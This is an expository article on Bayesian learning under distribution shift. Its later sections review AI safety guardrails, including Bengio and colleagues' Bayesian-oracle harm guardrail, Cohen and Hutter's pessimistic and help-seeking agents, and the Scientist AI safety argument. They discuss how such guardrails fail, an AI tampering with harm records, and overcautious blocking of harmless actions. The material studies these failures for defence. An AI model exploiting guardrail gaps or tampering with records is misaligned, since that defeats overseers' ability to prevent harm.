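The first term accounts for which forecaster is used in each segment, and the other two account for when the switches happen. For 5 changes in 1,000 steps with α = 0.005, the two timing terms add 5 × 5.30 + 994 × 0.0050 = 31.5 nats. If the forecasters are nine coins with chances of heads from 0.1 to 0.9, specifying one for each of the six segments adds 13.2 nats.

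A changepoint learner with a hazard of 0.005 loses the same 31.5 nats to uncertainty about when changes occur. It also has to learn each new regime from scratch, which adds about 2.3 nats per regime to the loss if the coin alternates between 90% and 10% heads about every 167 flips.

Koolen and de Rooij's bound holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, whatever process produces them. However, it measures performance only relative to the available forecasters. If the coin moves to a regime that none of them describes, the bound guarantees only performance close to that of the best among poor forecasters.

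The designer also has to choose α before seeing the data, and setting it too high can do more harm than setting it too low. The timing of the five changes adds 31.5 nats of loss at the right rate, but 38.5 if the rate is ten times too low and 66 if it is ten times too high. Most of the 66 nats come from the steps at which nothing changed. Koolen and de Rooij describe versions that learn the rate from the data or reduce it over time.

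### How the methods compare

The table compares the methods on the coin. The forecasts come after 1,000 flips with 90% heads and then five tails. The losses are in nats beyond those of someone who always knows the true chance of heads. They cover 1,000 flips in which that chance either stays at 90% or switches five times between 90% and 10%. For the last two methods, the losses are upper bounds.

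| Method | What it assumes about change | Forecast of heads after five tails | Loss with no change | Loss with five changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant chance | There is none | 0.89 | 3 | 370 |
| Discounting by 5% | It is gradual and never stops | 0.70 | 16 | 95 |
| Changepoint model, hazard 0.005 | It is sudden, and the new regime is unrelated to the old | 0.15 | 8 | 46 |
| Fixed share, nine coins, α = 0.005 | It is sudden, and the new regime is on the list | 0.2 | 7 | 45 |

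The example favours the last two methods because the changes are large and sudden. Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2024), in *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments*, tested cases where changes are smaller or more gradual. Their framework describes each method by its forecasting model, the variable it uses to represent change, and how that variable alters the prior for the next step. Two further choices determine how to approximate the posteriors. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025), a longer treatment of the same framework, notes that most methods assume either abrupt change or gradual drift. Duran-Martin and colleagues added a hybrid that moves partway back to the prior when a change looks possible and resets completely when one looks likely.

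In one experiment, a small neural network forecast electricity demand an hour ahead from weather data, on a series that included the start of the COVID-19 lockdown in March 2020. Before the lockdown, a changepoint method that kept only the most probable run length reset about twice a day, following the daily cycle of demand. After the lockdown flattened that cycle, the method stopped resetting and adapted slowly. Duran-Martin and colleagues suggest that the changes were no longer abrupt enough to trigger a reset. The hybrid and a simple method that adds variance at each step adapted fastest, and the hybrid had the lowest error over the whole series.

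The methods' ranking depended on the amount of computation as well as the kind of change. In a simulated task with slow drift and a 1% chance of a jump at each step, the changepoint method did worst when it kept one run length, but could beat the hybrid when it kept more than three. On a task with steady periodic drift, keeping more run lengths improved the changepoint method, but it never matched the hybrid.

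Outliers cause a different failure. Duran-Martin and colleagues simulated data with occasional extreme values and gave the changepoint method a Gaussian noise model, under which such values are almost impossible unless something has changed. The method kept resetting, and until the first real change it did worse than a learner that assumed nothing would change. A version that gave less weight to extreme observations reset less often and had the lowest error. A misspecified noise model can therefore make outliers look like changes, so a deployer should check it before raising the hazard rate.

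Finding the changes and forecasting well are also separate goals. In another simulation, the hybrid forecast best, though it detected far fewer changes than the method that came closest to the true number.

### Updating a neural network as outcomes arrive

A Kalman filter for a neural network has to track all the weights and the covariance between every pair of them, so the memory and computation it needs grow at least with the square of the number of weights. Two methods from September 2026 reduce these requirements in different ways.

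In *Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking*, Gerson, Routtenberg and colleagues (2026) run the filter on a few hundred numbers, which a second network turns into a full set of weights. They train this second network beforehand on labelled sequences of drifting data, so it learns which changes in the weights tend to be useful. They tested the method, AURA, on images whose corruption changed gradually over 1,000 steps. Each step supplied 100 images, a few of them labelled. The table gives classification errors in percent.

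| Method | Labels per step | Digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0 | 47.9 | 41.8 | 37.4 |
| Gradient descent | 5 | 7.5 | 29.5 | 37.9 |
| Kalman filter on the last layer | 5 | 19.7 | 30.6 | 31.3 |
| AURA | 5 | 2.8 | 16.1 | 29.5 |
| AURA | 15 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 26.7 |
| ROID | 0 | 2.6 | 16.0 | 26.5 |

With the same five labels, AURA had a lower error than the other two methods on every dataset. Its advantage depends on training sequences that resemble the coming drift, much as an amortized network depends on its simulator. Gerson and colleagues also note that AURA uses the filter to steer the updates and does not keep a posterior over the network's weights. Its forecasts therefore lack the estimates of epistemic uncertainty that make a Bayesian network attractive under shift.

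In *Full-Covariance Smoothing of Bayesian Neural Networks for Online Adaptation*, Wright, Jing and colleagues (2026) keep a distribution over a network's weights and update it layer by layer, in one pass per observation. On a two-class problem whose data rotated abruptly every 500 samples, their network averaged 92.2% accuracy when tested on each sample before learning from it. They also attached a small network of this kind to a pretrained model that controlled a simulated robot arm, and rotated the arm's frame of reference by 18 degrees every 60 samples. The robot completed 79.8% of its tasks on average, compared with about 63% for two earlier Bayesian methods and 49.4% for an ordinary network that also trained on stored recent samples.

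Wright and colleagues concede that their updating rule assumes a fixed target, so the network adapts "without a principled model of drift". That is a reason for caution about long deployments. The coin learner that assumed constancy would also have adapted quickly if the change had come after 60 flips, and was slow only because it had already seen 1,000. A useful test of such a network would therefore introduce a change after a long stable period. The computation required also rises steeply with the width of each layer, and the tested networks had at most 50 units per layer.

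### Why tracking needs outcomes

Every method above except ROID learns about a change by comparing forecasts with outcomes. In the changepoint update, only the factor p(y | r) can favour a short run over a long one, and the learner cannot compute it without observing y.

The hazard rate still affects forecasts when the learner cannot observe the flips. With a hazard rate of 1/200, the probability that a regime has ended reaches one half after 138 unobserved flips. By then, a learner that had forecast 0.90 forecasts about 0.70, halfway to the 0.5 it would give an unknown coin. It is suitably less confident, but it cannot tell whether a change occurred or in which direction.

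ROID nearly matched AURA without any labels because corruption changes how an image looks without changing what it shows, so the images themselves contained evidence of the shift. If only p(y | x) had changed, the unlabeled images would have given ROID no evidence of it.

Late outcomes also add to the loss. Right after the coin switches, a forecast of 0.90 loses 1.76 nats per flip. If outcomes arrive 50 flips late, the learner loses 88 nats per change before it receives any evidence of the change. A score that predicts events within 90 days cannot track conditions that change every month, whatever method is used to update it.

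### Regimes mixed in different proportions

Until outcomes arrive, a deployer has to rely on the mix of conditions in the training data. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, considers a world that alternates between a calm regime and a crisis regime, where deployment contains them in different proportions from training. For a fixed model, the change in the error rate is exactly

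(crisis share in deployment − crisis share in training) × (error in crisis − error in calm)

Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of cases in calm periods and 25% in crises. If crises made up 10% of the training data but make up 40% of deployment, the model's overall error rate rises from 7% to 13%. A better model can lower the error rate in crises, but the share of cases that fall in crises depends on when crises occur.

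Poudel tested this on 25 years of daily prices for ten stock indices, training five types of model on eight years of data to predict whether an index would rise the next day and evaluating them on the following two years. Poudel predicted the penalty from the mismatch in crisis share and how easily a classifier could tell the regimes apart. The predicted penalty had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of the actual change in error, but calculating it required the crisis share of the two test years, which nobody would have known in advance. With training data alone, the correlation was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero.

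The higher figure is less impressive than it looks, because the mismatch in crisis share is a factor in both quantities correlated. The lower one may be partly due to Poudel's estimate of the future share, which was the daily chance of moving from calm to crisis. That estimate works for tomorrow but is wrong over two years. For example, if 1% of calm days lead into a crisis and 3% of crisis days lead out of one, crises occupy 25% of days in the long run. Correcting this might not help much, because a deployer would naturally use the share in the training data as the long-run estimate, which predicts no mismatch.

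If the training data contains no crises, the deployer faces the same problem as with the coin that always started heads-up. Poudel proves that no amount of calm data can protect a learner against every possible kind of crisis.

Poudel proposes using the formula to examine failures afterwards and to test a system against assumed crisis rates beforehand. In the example above, a deployer who can tolerate a 10% error rate can accept a crisis share of up to 25%. Someone who knows the setting can then judge how likely the share is to exceed 25%.

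## Acting when mismatch cannot be ruled out

Even after correcting for known shifts and setting up monitoring, a deployer may have to act on forecasts for conditions that the training data did not cover. The standard Bayesian rule is to act on the forecast averaged over hypotheses. A more cautious deployer can act on the worst plausible hypothesis, or hand the case to a person when plausible hypotheses disagree. These cautious rules can give stronger guarantees against harm, but they block some useful actions and take more of people's time.

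### How an average can hide a danger

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee decides by vote, it may outvote that member and approve something harmful.

Suppose ten equally probable hypotheses remain after training, and a hospital is considering a drug for a kind of patient absent from the training data. The risk of serious harm is 1% under nine of the hypotheses and 60% under the tenth. The average is 6.9%, so a hospital that accepts risks of up to 10% would approve the drug. But if the tenth hypothesis is true, more than half of the patients given the drug will be seriously harmed.

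If the ten hypotheses are equally likely to be true, 6.9% is the right risk for a single patient. Among a thousand patients, the expected number harmed is 69, but the actual number will be about 10 if one of the nine is right and about 600 if the tenth is. A hospital that could tolerate 69 cases but not 600 needs to know both possible outcomes. The weights on the hypotheses may also be wrong, since for such patients they depend on the prior.

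### Keeping the truth in a plausible set

Bengio and colleagues consider only plausible hypotheses when assessing an action's risk, and they prove that the true hypothesis is probably among them if it has positive prior weight. The bound on total log loss requires the same condition. A rule that used the highest risk under any hypothesis would forbid almost everything, since a large class usually contains some hypothesis under which a given action is disastrous.

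The proof follows the inverse of the truth's posterior weight. When an observation y arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies this inverse by M(y)/μ(y), where M(y) is the probability that the learner's averaged forecast gave to y, and μ(y) is the true probability. Averaged over the outcomes that the true process can produce, the multiplier is

Σ μ(y) × M(y)/μ(y) = Σ M(y) ≤ 1

The inverse weight therefore never grows on average. If the truth's prior weight is w, the inverse starts at 1/w. Ville's inequality, which limited false alarms in the betting test, then implies that the chance of its ever reaching 1/(δw) is at most δ. Equivalently,

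P( the truth's posterior weight never falls below δw ) ≥ 1 − δ

Like the log-loss bound, this result holds through any shift that the true hypothesis describes.

To form the plausible set, the learner ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight. It includes a hypothesis if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δw, the true hypothesis stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. While it is there, the highest harm probability given by any hypothesis in the set is at least as high as the true one, for every action and input.

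With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. The set then starts with all 1,024, and a hypothesis drops out only when the data favour its rivals by about 20,000 to 1. If a coin's true chance of heads is 0.7, ruling out 0.5 by that standard takes about 120 flips.

A hypothesis that differs from the truth only on unfamiliar inputs never drops out of the learner's set of plausible hypotheses. This protects the learner when the hypothesis correctly predicts a danger absent from the training data. But hypotheses that wrongly predict disaster from harmless, untried actions also stay in the set, so the learner avoids those actions. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem, along with computing the posterior, finding the most cautious plausible hypothesis at run time, and accounting for approximation errors.

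The set can also help protect the records the learner relies on. The hypotheses "harm has occurred" and "someone has recorded harm" make identical predictions as long as the records are accurate, so with a small enough α, the set will probably keep both. A system that counts tampering with the records as harmful can then try to avoid the first instance of tampering, before any data have separated the two hypotheses.

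For independent observations from a fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler bound. With enough data, the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior weight and harm probability has a harm probability at least as high as the true one. But a deployer cannot tell from the theorem how much data is enough, and the theorem requires every pair of hypotheses to differ in the probabilities they give to observations. The two hypotheses about the coin that always started heads-up in training do not meet this condition.

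### Deaths and rewards on an exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had ten yes-or-no features, which the learner could see. A hidden list, one of 2^10 (1,024) possible lists, determined which features paid off. An arm's average reward was the number of its features that paid off, and each reward included random noise. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded, which counted as a death and ended the episode. The threshold was about the average reward expected from the best arm, so the most rewarding arms were also the most dangerous. The experiment consisted of 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps each.

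A guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated risk of explosion exceeded a set limit. If it blocked all ten arms, the episode ended. The four guardrails differed in how they estimated risk.

| Risk estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| True risk, which a real deployer would not know | Almost no deaths with a strict limit, but many with a limit of 0.1 |
| Average over the posterior | No deaths with a strict limit; frequent deaths and usually less reward than with the true risk when the limit was looser |
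| Highest risk in the plausible set | Depended strongly on α |
| Risk under the hypothesis with the highest product of weight and risk | About as cautious as the plausible set with a small α |

When α was close to 1, the plausible-set guardrail rarely blocked an arm, and deaths were frequent. Taking more risk increased the reward at first, but with a limit of 0.1, early deaths eventually began to reduce it. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few deaths and little reward. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like the posterior average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse.

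The theorem gives no guarantee at those intermediate values. Its lower bound on the chance of keeping the truth in the set is 1 − α/w, which is negative here for any α above about 0.001. In practice, the guardrail overestimated the risk much more often than the theorem required. But with a large α, most of those overestimates were for the safer arms, and the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of arms that had a 50% chance of exploding.

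The experiment's design also favoured averaging. The simulation drew the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the learner used as its prior, so the averaged risks were calibrated. A pessimistic rule should help more when the prior poorly matches deployment conditions, but this experiment did not test that case.

The deaths under the true-risk guardrail show that the limit must also depend on the number of actions. If each of 25 actions has a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%. Keeping that chance below 5% requires a limit of about 0.2% per action.

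### Asking when plausible models disagree

If an expert is available, a learner can ask for help instead of refusing to act. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents such a learner, which imitates an expert called the demonstrator. It keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator and forms a plausible set by the same α rule. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives that action. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the learner asks the demonstrator to choose.

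Suppose one plausible model predicts that a doctor would treat a patient with probability 0.9 and wait with probability 0.1, while another predicts 0.6 and 0.4. The learner treats the patient with probability 0.6, waits with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3. The learner would never ask if the models agreed exactly, and would always ask if each gave probability 1 to a different action.

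As long as the true model is in the set, the learner is never more likely than the demonstrator to take an action unaided. When the learner asks for help, the demonstrator may also choose that action. So if the demonstrator takes an action with probability p and the learner asks with probability q, the total probability of the action is at most (1 + q)p.

Cohen and colleagues prove that requests become rare, which matters because these small excesses could build up over a long run. They also prove an upper limit on the probability of any event that would have been unlikely if the demonstrator had been in charge throughout. In the online discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen said that this limit includes a constant factor of about 40 and depends on the prior weight on the truth. He thought a better proof could probably improve it.

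The theorems don't require later conditions to resemble earlier ones, because the learner has no separate training phase and can ask for help at any time. They do require the demonstrator's true policy to have positive prior weight.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. For each client, four features, such as vegetarian options, each have a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3^12, or 531,441, possible models of the agent. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly fail to match the right probabilities. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the learner asked for help an average of 487 times, and no client left. About three in eight steps called for a recommendation, and the learner asked for help on about 4% of those.

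The learner managed this with an α of 10^-14, whereas the slot-machine guardrail blocked almost everything when α was close to zero. One reason is that, in doubtful cases, the guardrail blocks the arm and gets no evidence about it, while the learner asks the demonstrator, whose answer is evidence about the models that disagreed. When such evidence is plentiful, a smaller α adds little delay, because reducing α a thousandfold means that removing a model from the set takes only about 7 more nats of evidence against it.

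### How many questions the learner may need

A harder problem could still require far too many requests. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagined N hypotheses about a deterministic demonstrator, all of which fit the past data and one of which is correct. On each of the next N decisions, a different hypothesis disagrees with the other N − 1, which all agree. The dissenter is usually wrong, but on one unknown decision it is the correct hypothesis and all the others are wrong.

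The learner can't tell which decision that is, and following the majority on it could be catastrophic, so it must keep asking until that decision arrives. This may take N requests. If the hypotheses start with equal weight, the worst-case number of requests is the inverse of the truth's prior weight, but the total log loss of a learner that averages over the hypotheses grows only with the logarithm of that inverse. Cohen agreed that no better limit on requests was possible in general, and said the limit he had proved was worse.

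Kosoy sketched a way to need fewer requests. She assumed two possible actions, deterministic hypotheses, and a learner that predicts the action with more weight behind it. Her troublesome hypotheses are those that fit the past data but make a harmful error on some later decision. Her sketch uses two known quantities. Here δ is a lower limit on the truth's prior weight, not a failure probability as above, and ε is an upper limit on the total prior weight of the troublesome hypotheses. She also assumed that

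- predictions are safe if they come from any part of the prior that contains no troublesome hypotheses, and
- asking for help never makes safe behaviour unsafe.

The learner first discards every hypothesis whose prior weight is below δ. For each decision, it adds up the prior weight of the remaining hypotheses that support each action. If one action leads by more than ε, the learner takes it, because removing all the troublesome hypotheses could not reverse that lead. It also takes an action that has all the weight. Otherwise it asks, then removes every hypothesis that the answer contradicts.

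While the total remaining weight is much larger than ε, the learner asks only when the two sides are almost equal, so each answer removes about half the weight. After about log(1/ε) requests, the remaining weight is down to about ε. Each surviving hypothesis has a weight of at least δ, so at most about ε/δ are left, and each further request removes at least one. The total is roughly

log(1/ε) + ε/δ

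With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001, the two parts are about 7 and 100 requests. A limit based on the truth's prior weight alone would be 1/δ, or 10,000 requests.

Christiano accepted that this settled the question for Bayesian predictors and deterministic demonstrators. For demonstrators who act partly at random, he expected the number of requests to grow with ε²/δ², which would again be 10,000 in this example. He thought ε/δ might be 2^100 or more, in which case making that many requests and running all the relevant hypotheses would both be impossible. He also questioned the assumption that waiting is safe, since many systems might stop to ask at the same moment.

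Much of the disagreement was about how many troublesome hypotheses outweigh the truth. Cohen pointed out that one request, not n, is enough to expose the error of a single rival with n times the truth's weight. Christiano replied that if a rival's description is 100 bits shorter than the truth's, adding useless bits to it produces about 2^100 rivals whose descriptions are all still shorter than the truth's. Neither side had a way to measure the ratio for a real system, so a deployer can't yet use the formula to plan how many experts to hire.

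### When the truth is outside the class

The guarantees so far can fail if none of the learner's hypotheses is true. Suppose heads is harmful and the coin is fair, but the learner considers only two chances of heads, 0.2 and 0.8. Even with α = 0.00005, a surplus of eight tails removes 0.8 from the plausible set. After 10,000 flips, there is about a 47% chance that only 0.2 remains. The learner's supposedly pessimistic estimate of the risk is then 0.2, although the true risk is 0.5.

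One response is to let a hypothesis be a set of distributions. For example, a hypothesis could be only that each flip of a coin has a chance of heads between 0.2 and 0.8. This is true of both a fair coin and a coin whose chance of heads drifts within that range. With such imprecise probabilities, a common decision rule is to choose the action with the highest worst-case expected payoff.

Suppose the lowest chance of heads in the learner's range is 0.2, and a bet costs 1 unit if the coin lands tails. If the bet pays 5 units for heads, its worst-case expected payoff is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the learner accepts. If it pays 3 units, the worst case is −0.2 and the learner refuses, although the bet would earn an average of 1 unit with a fair coin. If the chance of heads can change freely within the range from flip to flip, past flips cannot narrow the range for the next one. The learner would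 then keep refusing the 3-unit bet unless it also considered narrower ranges and had a rule for moving to them.

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning from hypotheses of this kind. In the online discussion, Kosoy described an infra-Bayesian hypothesis as one that models only the parts of reality that the available computing power can handle. Christiano was unsure whether the approach would work. Infra-Bayesianism weakens the assumption of realizability without removing it, because the true process must still lie within one of the sets.

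An ordinary Bayesian learner can also apply a worst-case rule to its most probable hypotheses. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a reinforcement learning agent that does this. The agent collects world models in descending order of posterior weight until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β of the total. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

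Suppose three models have posterior weights of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The expected rewards from two policies are:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold policy | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.84 |
| Careful policy | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.59 |

Averaging favours the bold policy. With β = 0.95, the agent considers the first two models and chooses the careful policy, because its worst case is 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the bold policy. With β = 0.85, it considers only the first model and chooses the bold policy.

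A pessimistic agent avoids trying new things, so it may never discover a better policy. Cohen and Hutter therefore let it defer to a mentor. The agent samples one world model and one model of the mentor from its posterior, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. It defers if the mentor's value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while the chance that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that, for any event in a chosen broad class, a large enough β makes it very likely that the agent will never be the first to cause it. Designers do not have to specify the event in advance. But the true environment must be among the agent's models, and the calculations are intractable in general. They also cite a 2003 study by Gaskett, which found that extreme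 pessimism did more harm than good.

### Can a trained predictor be trusted as the guardrail?

A guardrail based on a large network can only approximate the posterior, and its errors might combine to let something harmful through. LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, argues that this is very unlikely if training meets certain conditions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument for a proposed system called Scientist AI. Its network would learn to estimate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language, given a fixed dataset.

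The designers would label most text in that dataset as a person's claim, so that the network must infer whether the claim is true. Training would reward the network for matching the posterior, never for what happens after it answers. Separate code would withhold an answer if the network estimates that giving it, rather than no answer, would raise the odds of a specified harm by too much.

Bengio and colleagues call a network dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail would raise the odds of the harm beyond a chosen limit. They group all possible networks into bands with similar training loss, and prove that at every stage of training

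P( the network is dangerous ) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band before training, when the weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The inequality follows almost immediately once C has a finite limit, which is an assumption. The wider safety argument also assumes that

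- the hypothesis class contains a correct causal model of the world,
- every future event follows a mechanism that also governed some past event, although the learner may not know which mechanism is right, and
- the guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable if it used the exact posterior, even though many answers that each add a small risk could add up to a large one.

Nobody can yet calculate C or R directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and training does not reward such coordination. They give the example of a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail must fail 100 times for each of 100 users. If 1% of networks made each error, and the errors were independent, the share of networks making all 10,000 errors would be 10^-20,000.

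The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the errors of a real network may well share a cause. For example, the CoinRun agent repeatedly ran past the coin because its internal features did not represent the coin. If 1% of networks ignored the same warning sign, and this caused all 10,000 errors, the share of dangerous networks would be about 1%.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous networks might not be rare if the harmful errors hardly affect the training loss. To prevent this, they require training to give safety questions a minimum weight. This helps when the data and prior together give a clear answer that training can compute. They also suggest searching for dangerous networks among trained and untrained ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

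### What the argument leaves open

Bengio and colleagues define danger by the exact posterior's estimate of the harm, not by the harm that would actually occur. They treat the question of whether the data contain enough information to recognise a hazard as separate. If the training data do not show how a drug affects a new kind of patient, a network could match the posterior perfectly and still estimate the risk poorly. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary of the work for general readers, also says that the work does not cover isolated honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of more capable agents built on the predictor.

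The argument gives little protection on unfamiliar questions. Bengio and colleagues assume that, with more training, the network's answers approach the posterior on nearly all the questions it will receive in deployment. From this they prove that unjustified confidence becomes rare. But after any finite amount of training, the network may still be badly overconfident on some unusual questions. These might make up one question in 10,000 in the expected mix, where the errors would look negligible, but one in five on a new ward. A deployer would have to show that the assumption holds for the new mix before relying on the proof.

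Published criticism of the 2026 argument is scarce. The essay *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the broader proposal neglects the consequences of success and would run into the same alignment failures as AI agents. It also describes an AI that can predict the world but can't model itself as a philosophically difficult idea.

The 2026 design models the effects of its own published forecasts. Suppose a hospital would have a 60% chance of running out of beds if nobody expected a shortage. Staff respond to warnings, so publishing a forecast of r lowers the chance to 0.6 − 0.5r. The consistent forecast is 0.4, because publishing it lowers the chance to 0.4. Other problems may have several consistent forecasts or none, and the design leaves the choice to separate code whose explicit rules people can audit.

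Withholding an answer can also cause harm, and Bengio and colleagues say such cases need separate analysis. Suppose patients in the opening example have a 70% risk of the same serious harm without the drug. A guardrail with a 10% limit would block the drug if it used the highest plausible risk, 60%. Yet the drug is safer than no treatment under all ten hypotheses, so a worst-case rule that compared both options would approve it.
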